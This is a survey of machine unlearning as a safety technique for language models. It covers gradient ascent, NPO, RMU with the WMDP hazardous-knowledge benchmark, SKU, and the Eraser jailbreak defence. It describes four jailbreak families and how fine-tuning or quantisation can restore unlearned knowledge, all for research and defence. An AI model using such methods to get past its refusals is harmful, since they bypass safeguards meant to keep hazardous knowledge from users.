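# Unlearning as a safety technique for language models: the 2024 position papers and the jailbreak defences

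## What unlearning means for a language model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. Researchers first worked on it for privacy, to handle requests to delete personal data that a company had already used to train a model. It has a second use in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer who finds that a model can help design a weapon may want to remove that ability, rather than just have the model refuse to use it. In 2024, some researchers proposed unlearning as a foundation for safe language models, others built defences with it, and still others argued that it cannot do what people ask of it.

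### Where a language model keeps what it learned

A language model takes in a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers that are set by training. Training starts from random values, computes a loss that measures how bad the model's prediction was on a piece of text, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this many times is called gradient descent. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. High perplexity on a harmful answer means that the model is unlikely to produce that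 answer.

This procedure does not assign each fact to a specific location in the model, though researchers know something about where facts end up. A survey, *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), describes the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, as rough stores of key–value pairs and the main carriers of factual recall. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, facts are stored more in the attention modules, which pass information between positions. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that storage also depends partly on task format, so a model may use different parameters for the same fact when the form of the question changes.

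Some of what a model learns comes from no particular document. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters. Once training data filled that capacity, the models memorised less about individual texts and began to generalise. A generalisation is not stored as a separate record that someone could delete, and it can't be traced to a single source.

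### Refusal training and jailbreaks

After the first long training run, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, without targeting the knowledge behind the answers. Developers often do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of the model's answers steer the training. Too much refusal training causes over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests that look harmful.

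A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Four families recur in tests of unlearning defences:

- Fixed role-play templates place the harmful request inside a ready-made fictional scene.
- Automated prompt search uses a program to vary the prompt until the model complies.
- Persuasive rewording restates the request with reasons for granting it.
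- Forced opening words make the model's reply start as a compliant answer would.

Researchers usually score such tests by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under attack, as rated by a judge that is typically another model. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so anyone who gets past the refusal gets the answer. Unlearning is appealing because, if it removed the knowledge, getting past the refusal would not help an attacker.

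### From deletion requests to language models

The term "unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, used it to mean reversing the effect of chosen data on a trained system. Europe's highest court had recently recognised a "right to be forgotten", and by October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling. Cao and Yang addressed the harder problem of undoing what a system had already computed from data before someone asked for its removal. They had security in mind as well as privacy, since an attacker who slips bad examples into a malware detector's training data leaves the detector damaged until someone reverses their effect.

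Cao and Yang (2015) rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depends on the training data only through a few sums. To forget an example, the operator subtracts its contribution from each sum and recomputes the model. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day.

An example's contribution cannot simply be subtracted from a trained neural network. Each training step starts from the parameters left by the previous steps, so an early example affects every step after it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines unlearning by comparison with a model that never saw the data. Because training is partly random, two runs on the same data end with different parameters, so the definition compares distributions of models. A procedure unlearns an example if training on the example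 and then applying the procedure yields the same distribution of models as training without the example.

Retraining from scratch meets the definition but requires the full computation of a new training run. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced that computation with a scheme named SISA. They split the data into separate shards, trained one model on each, and combined the models' predictions, for instance by majority vote. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model whose shard held the data, starting from the last state saved before that data came in. On a simple task with purchase records, this was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, although starting from an already trained network reduced the drop to about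 two points. These results are discouraging for sharding a large language model, whose abilities depend on training one big network on a great deal of data.

This work established the field's main distinction, between exact and approximate unlearning. *Exact unlearning* means retraining without the chosen data, or using a procedure that guarantees the same result. *Approximate unlearning* alters the existing model, usually by further training, to try to get a similar result. A 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested how close approximate methods come to retraining. Contestants had to alter a small image network so that it matched networks retrained without certain faces. Even on this small network, the winning entry scored about 0.12 on the organisers' measure, well short of the retrained networks' score of about 0.19. The simplest baseline scored about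 0.06.

The legal demand for unlearning comes from Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Machine-learning researchers often read it as covering models trained on the data, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this reading is still disputed.

Privacy was still the main concern when unlearning was first applied to language models. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) took passages that models of up to 2.7 billion parameters had memorised and trained the models to increase the loss on them instead of reducing it. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model could reproduce it no better than text it had never seen. The larger models lost little of their general ability.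 Unlearning many passages at once did damage it, but unlearning them in smaller batches reduced the damage.

A year later, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) applied the same backward step to harmful answers in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, and presented it as a cheap alternative to RLHF. Unlearning needs only examples of bad answers, which developers can collect from user reports or by attacking their own model, whereas RLHF needs good answers that people have to write. With OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, the method cut the rate of harmful replies to unfamiliar harmful prompts from 53% to 3%, but the model mostly produced blank space or nonsense instead. Yao and colleagues accepted this as the best available outcome when training contains no example of a good reply. That is reasonable, but the result falls short of a model that has lost one ability and kept the others.

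### From training examples to knowledge and abilities

Yao and colleagues also dropped the old standard of success, which was whether the result resembled a retrained model. They instead judged unlearning by how far the model's answers to harmful prompts moved from the bad examples, which did not have to come from its training data.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) describe the change with two definitions in *UnUnlearning*. *Unlearning for privacy* is meant to remove the knowledge in a particular subset of the training data, so that the result is indistinguishable, exactly or approximately, from a model retrained without that subset. *Unlearning for content regulation* is meant to remove knowledge believed to be associated with producing impermissible content, whichever training data it came from. The second definition mentions no retrained model, and it is hard to see how it could,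 because there may be no clear subset to leave out. A model might work out a dangerous procedure from chemistry textbooks, none of which is itself objectionable.

*Machine Unlearning in 2024*, a position post by Ken Ziyu Liu (2024) from Stanford, makes a similar division based on motives. One motive is access revocation, which treats data as something the developer has borrowed and should be able to return. Liu doubts that this view fits, and compares the data to a cheesecake of Alice's that Bob has eaten. Alice would much rather be paid than have Bob vomit it up. For private and copyrighted data, Liu therefore takes seriously alternatives such as paying the owners, or collecting deletion requests and honouring them at the next scheduled retraining.

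The other motive, which covers safety, is model correction, where a developer wants to fix something undesirable that the model learned. Liu's candidates for removal include hazardous knowledge, hidden triggers planted by an attacker, manipulative behaviour, bias, and power-seeking tendencies. Because the law doesn't require these corrections, Liu thinks developers can be more lenient about guarantees, as they already are when they release models they judge safe enough. Unlearning is then one option alongside refusal training and content filters, and developers should weigh its drawbacks against theirs.

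The leniency seems reasonable, but it makes testing much more important, and Liu acknowledges that the testing is awkward. With exact unlearning, Liu writes, "the algorithm is the proof". But when the request is to remove a piece of knowledge, nobody can list all the examples that contain it. Liu's example is the fact that Biden was US president, which appears throughout news reports, books and casual messages. It is also unclear whether unlearning Biden entails unlearning the colour of his cat, and what the model should answer afterwards, if not that Biden is a politician. Liu also expects more fundamental knowledge to be harder to unlearn. A car accident in Palo Alto should be easy to unlearn, but unlearning that the sun rises every day may be impossible without creating contradictions, because so much other knowledge depends on it.

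For safety, researchers have mostly settled for measuring unlearning with multiple-choice questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides questions on hazardous knowledge, and a successful method should lower a model's score on them. *ICCU* (2026), a later unlearning paper, counts 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. It also uses MMLU, a general test across 57 subjects, to detect damage to the model's other capabilities.

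### Removal and suppression

A lower quiz score can result from either removal or suppression. *Removal* means the information no longer influences the model's parameters. *Suppression* means the information may remain in the parameters, but the model is less likely to output it. Bogen and colleagues list five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what its methods do. They classify most unlearning methods for generative AI as suppression, and consider them more like alignment techniques, such as refusal training, than actual unlearning.

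Even if the harmful answers stop, the difference matters, especially for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can train them further. If the information is still there, a little more training may bring it back, an effect known as relearning. Liu counts the speed of relearning as part of how well a model has forgotten. The difference may also matter for closed models, which users can reach only through prompts. *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) defines success for generative models as never producing the unwanted output under any prompt. This is a very strong condition, and a jailbreak is a search for a prompt that violates it.

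### The forget-and-retain objective

Most methods that alter a language model's parameters share one template. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, who want unlearning to become a basis of model safety, write it as follows:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f \mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

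Here θ is the model's parameters, x is a prompt, and ℓ is the loss on a response. The *forget set* D_f holds examples whose content the model should forget, and the *retain set* D_r holds examples that preserve its other abilities. The first term is the average forget loss, the second is the average retain loss, and λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the second relative to the first. Dual-use knowledge, which serves both beneficial and harmful ends, does not clearly belong in either set.

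The symbol y_f is the response the developer wants *after* unlearning. One option is a substitute. To make a model forget Harry Potter, researchers replaced "Quidditch" with "Skyball" in the training text, which risks teaching the model to make things up. Another option is "I don't know", but the model may then give that answer to questions it ought to answer. In a third option, gradient ascent, the developer specifies no response and simply trains the model away from the unwanted one. The forget term is then the *negative* of the ordinary loss on the unwanted answer, so minimising it makes that answer as improbable as possible.

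The choice of retain term also matters. Yao and colleagues found that ordinary training on harmless text did not protect the model well enough. Penalising any departure from the original model's probabilities on harmless prompts worked better. They also found that the harmful and harmless examples should have the same format. If the harmful examples are questions and answers and the harmless ones are passages from books, the model can learn to react to the format without unlearning the content.

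### Gradient ascent, and why it damages the whole model

Suppose a model can give only two replies to a prompt, a harmful one with probability 0.8 and a harmless one with probability 0.2. Let a single adjustable score s set the harmful reply's probability through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so that s starts at 1.39. The loss on the harmful reply is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to s is −(1 − p). Ordinary training would move s against this gradient and make the harmful reply more likely. Gradient ascent moves s along the gradient instead, so with a step size of 2, each step lowers s by 2(1 − p).

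| Step | Score s | Probability of harmful answer | Loss | Next change in s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.22 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.50 | −0.78 |
| 4 | −1.51 | 0.18 | 1.71 | −1.64 |
| 6 | −5.06 | 0.006 | 5.07 | −1.99 |
| 8 | −9.05 | 0.0001 | 9.05 | −2.00 |

By step 6 the harmful answer has a chance of less than one in a hundred, which is low enough for most purposes. But the push, shown in the last column, is now five times as strong as at the start, and it stays that strong for as long as training continues. Ordinary training slows down as predictions improve, because the loss cannot fall below zero. Gradient ascent has no such stopping point, because −ln p has no upper limit.

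In the example this does no harm, because s affects only one prompt. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so each further update to suppress an answer that is already gone also changes parameters the model needs for arithmetic, grammar and facts such as the capital of France.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. General performance soon dropped to zero and the model produced gibberish, a result they call catastrophic collapse. The quality of the forgetting improved briefly and then collapsed as well, because it is measured against a model that never read about the forgotten authors, and such a model would still write English.

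It is also hard to stop gradient ascent in time. When Yao and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B, the loss on the harmful examples had passed 60 after about 200 batches, yet the model still gave harmful replies. Presumably the training had made the exact answers in the forget set very improbable, but not other harmful answers. The harmful replies stopped only after about 1,000 batches, and by then the model was also answering ordinary questions with nonsense.

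A retain term pulls against the drift. Zhang and colleagues changed the forget term too. Their negative preference optimisation (NPO) multiplies the gradient-ascent push by a weight that depends on how far the answer's probability p has fallen from its original value p₀:

$$w = \frac{2\,p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + p_0^{\beta}}$$

The constant β is a positive number that the developer chooses. At the start p equals p₀ and the weight is 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. With β = 1, the weight at the probability reached in step 6 of the example would be about 0.016, and the next change in s would be −0.03, compared with −1.99 under gradient ascent. The NPO loss also has a lower bound, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes the method's greater stability to this bound. On TOFU, NPO gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget half of the authors,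 whereas earlier methods struggled with a tenth. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, but they suspect that some divergence is unavoidable in any method that tries to reverse training.

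## The case for unlearning as a basis of model safety

Researchers had ambitious plans for unlearning despite the instability of gradient ascent. The most ambitious plan is *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, which Liu and colleagues posted in February 2024 and later revised to cover newer results. They hope unlearning will become a "pivotal element" in how developers manage a language model over its lifetime, and possibly an essential foundation for safe and trustworthy generative AI.

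Liu and colleagues start from the fact that developers keep finding things in trained models that they wish the models had not learned. Retraining a large model after each discovery would be too slow and expensive. Alignment, the fine-tuning that makes a model follow instructions and respect human values, is much cheaper, but aligned models can still produce harmful answers. Unlearning would target the specific problem, and developers could repeat it whenever they found a new one. Most research has tried unlearning before alignment, but Liu and colleagues think it could also be used during and after alignment.

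The plan depends heavily on repeating the procedure, which current methods do badly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a long series of deletions and fine-tuning runs can weaken a model's general abilities, and that a later run can undo an earlier deletion.

### Unlearning as a cheaper alternative to human feedback

Part of the case is about cost. Yao and colleagues, all three of whom also co-wrote *Rethinking Machine Unlearning*, consider a developer with little money, who has few processors and can't pay people to write example answers. They argue that this developer should first stop the model from giving harmful answers and work on good ones later, because a single harmful answer among hundreds can lose a user's trust.

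RLHF is expensive for this developer. In its standard form, people write good answers for a first round of fine-tuning, their preferences between answers train a second model to give scores, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score well. Unlearning replaces all of this with one round of training on bad answers and ordinary prompts, in which Yao and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

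$$L = \epsilon_1 L_{\text{forget}} + \epsilon_2 L_{\text{random}} + \epsilon_3 L_{\text{normal}}$$

The forget loss is gradient ascent on the harmful answers, and the normal loss is the retain term. The random loss, which is new, trains the model to respond to each harmful prompt with a harmless answer to an unrelated question. This speeds up training when the model is very confident in the harmful answer, which is when gradient ascent alone is slow. It also trains the model to keep producing grammatical sentences, even if they are unrelated to the prompt.

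Yao and colleagues compared the method with RLHF on OPT-1.3B. The table gives results for 200 harmful prompts that were not in the forget set. The last column is the share of distinct tokens in the replies, which is low when a model repeats itself or prints blank space.

| Training | Harmful replies | Distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53% | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 38% | 0.81 |
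| Full RLHF | 7.5% | 0.88 |
| Unlearning without the random loss | 3% | 0.10 |
| Unlearning with the random loss | 7% | 0.82 |

Unlearning took about 2% of the time that full RLHF took on the same processor. Yao and colleagues conclude that unlearning can align a model better than RLHF, but the 3% in the fourth row comes from a model that mostly prints blanks. In the last row, which is a fairer comparison, unlearning and RLHF differ by one prompt in 200. Yao and colleagues also left most of the RLHF settings at their defaults and compared the methods on only one small model. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for unlearning's speed than for its quality of alignment.

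In a variant, Yao and colleagues replaced the random answers with a fixed refusal, and the rate of harmful replies was again 3%. A fixed refusal is more convenient for users, but it makes the procedure look much like refusal training with gradient ascent added. The model may have learned only to recognise harmful questions. Yao and colleagues accept this explanation for a parallel experiment on false answers, writing that the model only has to learn which questions to answer.

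### What counts as unlearning

Liu and colleagues ask for more than this. Under their definition, a method must efficiently and effectively eliminate the influence of chosen targets and remove the associated capabilities, while leaving the model's performance on everything else unchanged. They break this definition into four parts: the targets, the erasure of the targets' influence, effectiveness and efficiency.

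Unlearning can target the influence of particular data or a capability of the model. The influence of data matters most in law. The US Federal Trade Commission has required companies to destroy entire models trained on data without legal consent. In the best-known case, WW International had to destroy a model behind a weight-loss app because it contained children's health information. Removing only the effect of the illegal data would be a milder remedy. For safety, the capability matters more. The Harry Potter experiment also had this broader kind of target, since it was meant to stop the model from producing Harry Potter content, whether learned from the novels, blog posts or news articles.

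Liu and colleagues want researchers to study the data and the model's components together when erasing an influence. If researchers could find the layers or neurons behind an unwanted output, they could change only those, which should reduce both the computation and the damage to the rest of the model. This depends on knowledge having a location that researchers can find. There is reason for caution, because evidence suggests that a model may use different parameters for the same fact when the question takes a different form.

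The emphasis on components also explains why Liu and colleagues distrust methods that leave the parameters unchanged and use instructions or filters to block unwanted content. They cite work in which such guardrails matched fine-tuning on unlearning tests, but argue that the model may not have genuinely unlearned the content. They compare these methods to earlier defences for image classifiers that looked secure until attackers adapted to them.

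The effectiveness of unlearning depends on the *unlearning scope*, the boundary between in-scope questions, which the model should no longer be able to answer, and out-of-scope questions, which it should answer as before. Easy questions of either kind reveal little, so Liu and colleagues want tests to include hard ones. Hard in-scope questions include paraphrases, questions that require several steps of reasoning through the forgotten fact, and translations, since unlearning with English examples may not carry over to other languages. Hard out-of-scope questions come from neighbouring subjects. For example, a model that has unlearned economics should still know econometrics.

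To set the scope of unlearning, a developer has to work out which facts imply one another, and Liu and colleagues concede that it may be unclear which abilities a model should keep. This is a serious problem for their definition, because a developer who can't say where the scope ends can't tell whether unlearning succeeded.

The last requirement, efficiency, covers computing time and feasibility. Computing time can still be considerable for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and feasibility matters because people who can only prompt a model cannot change its parameters.

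### The demand for adversarial testing

Liu and colleagues want researchers to attack their own unlearned models, because a determined attacker could still extract knowledge that ordinary questions don't reveal. They also propose *adversarial unlearning*, in which one part of the training process searches for prompts that recover the forgotten information and another trains the model to withstand them. The search requires more computation, which is another reason they want to confine the changes to a small part of the model.

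Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the field is far from meeting their standard. They report that jailbreaks, further training, and even storing the parameters at lower precision can bring back forgotten content. Nobody knows how unlearning affects the abilities that appear only in large models. Methods with mathematical guarantees work mostly on smaller models of other kinds and require training from scratch. Their paper therefore sets out a research programme more than it reports success, and it already contains many of the objections that critics later raised.

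### WMDP: a test for hazardous knowledge

The leading demonstration of unlearning for safety came the same year, when Li and colleagues presented the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Each of its 3,668 questions has four answer choices, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

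A public test of how to build weapons would help people build them. Li and colleagues therefore asked about knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or forms a component of hazardous knowledge, and removed anything their experts considered sensitive. The biology questions cover subjects such as virology and the history of biological weapons. The cybersecurity questions cover the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of it, and the chemistry questions cover the steps from obtaining materials to using a weapon.

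A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge it would need to help an attacker. A high score is harder to interpret because, as Li and colleagues point out, the model may still be unable to combine separate facts into a working plan.

To check that the proxy tracks the real hazard, they withheld 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the forgetting extends to more dangerous material, although the private questions were written through the same process as the public ones.

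### How RMU works

Li and colleagues tested Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Gradient ascent acts on the probabilities of a model's answers, whereas RMU acts on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. RMU is meant to scramble the activations for hazardous text at an early layer so that later layers can't use them.

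Before training starts, RMU draws a random direction **u**, a list of non-negative numbers with total length one, and keeps it fixed. It then minimises a forget loss and a retain loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \in D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

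$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Here M_updated(t) is the activation for token t in the model under training, and M_frozen(t) is the activation in an unchanged copy of the original. L_f and L_r are the numbers of tokens in the two texts. The constant c sets the length of the target vector, and α weights the retain loss.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers instead of thousands. Let **u** be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 6.5, the value Li and colleagues used for Zephyr-7B, so the target is (3.9, 5.2). If a token in a hazardous text has the activation (1, −1), its squared distance from the target is 2.9² + 6.2² = 46.85, and training reduces this by moving the activation towards the target. For a token in a harmless text, the retain loss is zero as long as the activation stays where it was. Shifting one of its numbers by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the squared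 distance, but α is 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, so the shift adds 12 to the total loss. Training therefore favours parameter changes that move the hazardous activations and leave the harmless ones in place.

Minimising the squared distance between an activation and its target avoids the runaway behaviour of gradient ascent, because this loss cannot fall below zero and its gradient shrinks as the activation approaches the target.

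An earlier version of RMU, called CUT, steered the model towards the activations of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues found that it worked because the activations became very large, which made them hard for the later layers to process. The direction made no difference, so RMU uses a random one.

RMU updates only the feed-forward parts of three neighbouring layers. The biology forget set is made up of research papers, and the cybersecurity forget set of passages from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. RMU never trains on the WMDP questions themselves, but the biology forget set includes the papers the experts used to write them. The biology results are therefore weaker evidence of how RMU would handle hazardous material from other sources.

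### Accuracy before and after

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models. The table shows their scores before and after unlearning. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except on MT-Bench, which measures the quality of a model's conversation.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
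| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Scores on the hazardous questions fell most of the way to chance, while general knowledge and conversational ability barely declined. No earlier method in the comparison did nearly as well. The method of Yao and colleagues left Zephyr-7B with 59.5% on the biology questions and cut its MT-Bench score to 1.00. The comparison wasn't quite fair to that method, because it was designed for questions and answers and Li and colleagues had to adapt it to long documents.

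However, the MMLU average hides a large loss, because virology and computer security are only two of its 57 subjects. After unlearning, two of the three models scored at about chance on virology. Training on Wikitext does nothing specific to preserve ordinary virology. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better without them, because training on material so close to the forget set brought back some of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove. Li and colleagues also chose not to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would justify the loss of general ability.

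Li and colleagues then tested whether the knowledge was still inside the model. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the correct answers from the activations at every layer, but the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated prompt search against Yi-34B with one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The search jailbroke the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. Both results favour RMU over a plain refusal, though the search used only two prompts and linear probes find only information stored in a simple form.

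Li and colleagues write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers, and they found that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the model's score. They therefore recommend RMU mainly for closed models, where the company controls the parameters and can unlearn just before offering the model to users, even after a customer has fine-tuned it. The public would get the unlearned model, while approved virologists and security professionals would get the original. This would spare legitimate experts much of the loss, but the company would have to verify its customers' identities and intentions.

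### The proposal in 2025 and 2026

RMU and WMDP are still the standard reference points for research on hazardous knowledge, and much of the later work tries to repair RMU. One problem with RMU is that developers have to find a suitable c for each model. Li and colleagues used 6.5 for Zephyr-7B but 300 for the other two models. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant, adaptive RMU, that makes the target's length proportional to that of the original activation. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises this family of methods for disturbing activations indiscriminately, even though hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap in those activations.

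The direction of the target also matters more than the work on CUT suggested. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one that represents truthfulness inside the model. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B still unlearned the targeted knowledge, and they also gave more truthful answers on a separate test. That side effect is welcome, but it shows that a method for removing knowledge can change other behaviour too, and a test limited to WMDP and MMLU would not detect this.

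Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, still describe unlearning as a "promising paradigm", almost two years after Liu and colleagues proposed it as a foundation for model safety. Liu and colleagues group toxic language and weapons knowledge together as harms that unlearning can reduce, but *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) argues that the two work differently inside a model and need different methods. It uses a modified RMU for dangerous knowledge and a separate procedure that acts on several layers for toxicity.

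*Position: The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) goes further and would reserve the word for removing the influence of a precisely specified dataset, with a retrained model as the standard of comparison. By that definition, neither RMU nor the method of Yao and colleagues is unlearning. The objection identifies a weakness in the broad definition, which sets no comparable standard of success, though renaming the methods would not change how well they work.

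## Eraser: a jailbreak defence that unlearns harmful answers

Li and colleagues built RMU to remove hazardous knowledge and tested it against only two jailbreak prompts. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) designed *Eraser* mainly to defend against jailbreaks. They posted the first version of the paper in April 2024 and later expanded it.

Some existing defences filter a model's inputs and outputs, and others train the model further to refuse harmful requests. Lu and colleagues argue that both leave the harmful knowledge in the model, so attackers may reach it by disguising their requests in new ways. They expect this to produce an "endless cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and developers, and propose to end it by removing the knowledge itself.

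Eraser works only if its training removes the harmful knowledge. Gradient ascent may suppress only the answers in the forget set, as seems to have happened early in Yao and colleagues' experiment. The case for Eraser therefore rests mostly on its test results.

Yao and colleagues used unlearning instead of RLHF, on models that had no safety training. Eraser is for a model that already refuses direct harmful requests, so Eraser's training has to preserve those refusals as well as the model's general knowledge.

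### SKU, an earlier method for direct questions

Two months before Eraser, *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different way to unlearn harmful answers. Its method, SKU, makes a copy of the model worse and then subtracts the change from the original.

SKU trains the copy in three ways at once. The copy learns to answer harmful prompts, to answer them with harmful replies that belong to other prompts, and to depart from the original model on harmless prompts. The last of these sounds perverse, but the subtraction should reverse it and so protect the model's ordinary answers. In symbols, with θ_o for the original parameters and θ_bad for those of the copy, the unlearned model is

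$$\theta_u = \theta_o - (\theta_{\text{bad}} - \theta_o)$$

If training raises a parameter from 0.50 to 0.53 in the copy, SKU sets it to 0.47 in the final model.

On Meta's Llama-2-7B, SKU cut the rate of harmful answers from 57% to 3% on prompts used in training and from 55% to 3.5% on new ones. Gradient ascent reached 2% and 1%, but it badly damaged the model's ordinary answers, raising their perplexity above 1,000, compared with about 25 for SKU and 20 for the original model. Without the mismatched replies, SKU's rate of harmful answers on the training prompts was 28.5% rather than 3%.

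SKU's ordinary answers were fluent but differed from the original model's. They scored −1.21 on a measure of similarity to the original model's answers, against 0.85 for the original itself. Liu, Dou and colleagues tested SKU only on direct questions, and they write that its resistance to jailbreaks was still unknown.

### Eraser's three training goals

To unlearn a harmful answer by gradient ascent, a developer first needs the answer, which a safety-trained model will not readily give. Lu and colleagues therefore had a publicly available model without safety training answer 520 harmful questions from AdvBench, a public test set, so a developer doesn't have to jailbreak the safety-trained model to collect training data. They assume that different answers to the same question are similar, so forgetting one should weaken the rest.

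The first loss is the gradient-ascent term:

$$L_f = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log p(y \mid T(x))\big]$$

Here x is a harmful question and y is the harmful answer. L_f is never positive, and it falls as the harmful answers become less likely. T adds random text before and after the question, and this text changes with each pass through the training data. This text imitates a jailbreak, which often places the harmful question inside a longer prompt. Lu and colleagues want the model to withhold the answer whenever the question is present, whatever surrounds it.

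The second loss, L_h, protects general knowledge. Lu and colleagues think gradient ascent mainly damages a model's understanding of the things a harmful text mentions. Their example is potassium nitrate, which is used in bombs but also in fertiliser and food preservation. The original Llama-2 listed nine uses for it. After gradient ascent on bomb-making answers, the model's answer included only a general statement that it had medical and industrial uses and a warning against using it without professional supervision.

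To prevent this, Lu and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, pick out the entities named in each harmful answer. They inserted each entity into one of ten question templates, such as one about what the entity is for, and recorded the original model's reply. Eraser then trains the new model to match the original's probabilities for every token of that reply, a technique called distillation. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ.

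This choice means that Eraser may not actually remove the harmful knowledge. It is meant to make the model forget how to make a bomb but keep its knowledge of each of the materials, and the model may be able to work out the procedure from that knowledge.

The third loss, L_r, applies the same kind of distillation to refusals. Lu and colleagues asked the original model the 520 harmful questions directly, recorded its refusals, and trained the new model to imitate them. They want the new model to refuse harmful questions and give reasons, whereas gradient ascent alone might make it produce nonsense.

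### A limit on how far the model forgets

Eraser gives gradient ascent the stopping point it otherwise lacks by combining the three losses as follows:

$$L = \max(0,\; \gamma + L_f) + L_h + L_r$$

The constant γ sets how much forgetting is enough, and Lu and colleagues set it to 2. If L_f is −1.2, then γ + L_f is 0.8, so the first term counts and training continues to make the harmful answers less likely. If L_f later falls to −2.3, then γ + L_f is −0.3, so the maximum is zero and the first term drops out. Training then works only on L_h and L_r, which repair the damage to general knowledge and refusals. If these repairs raise L_f to −1.9, the first term becomes 0.1 and training lowers L_f again.

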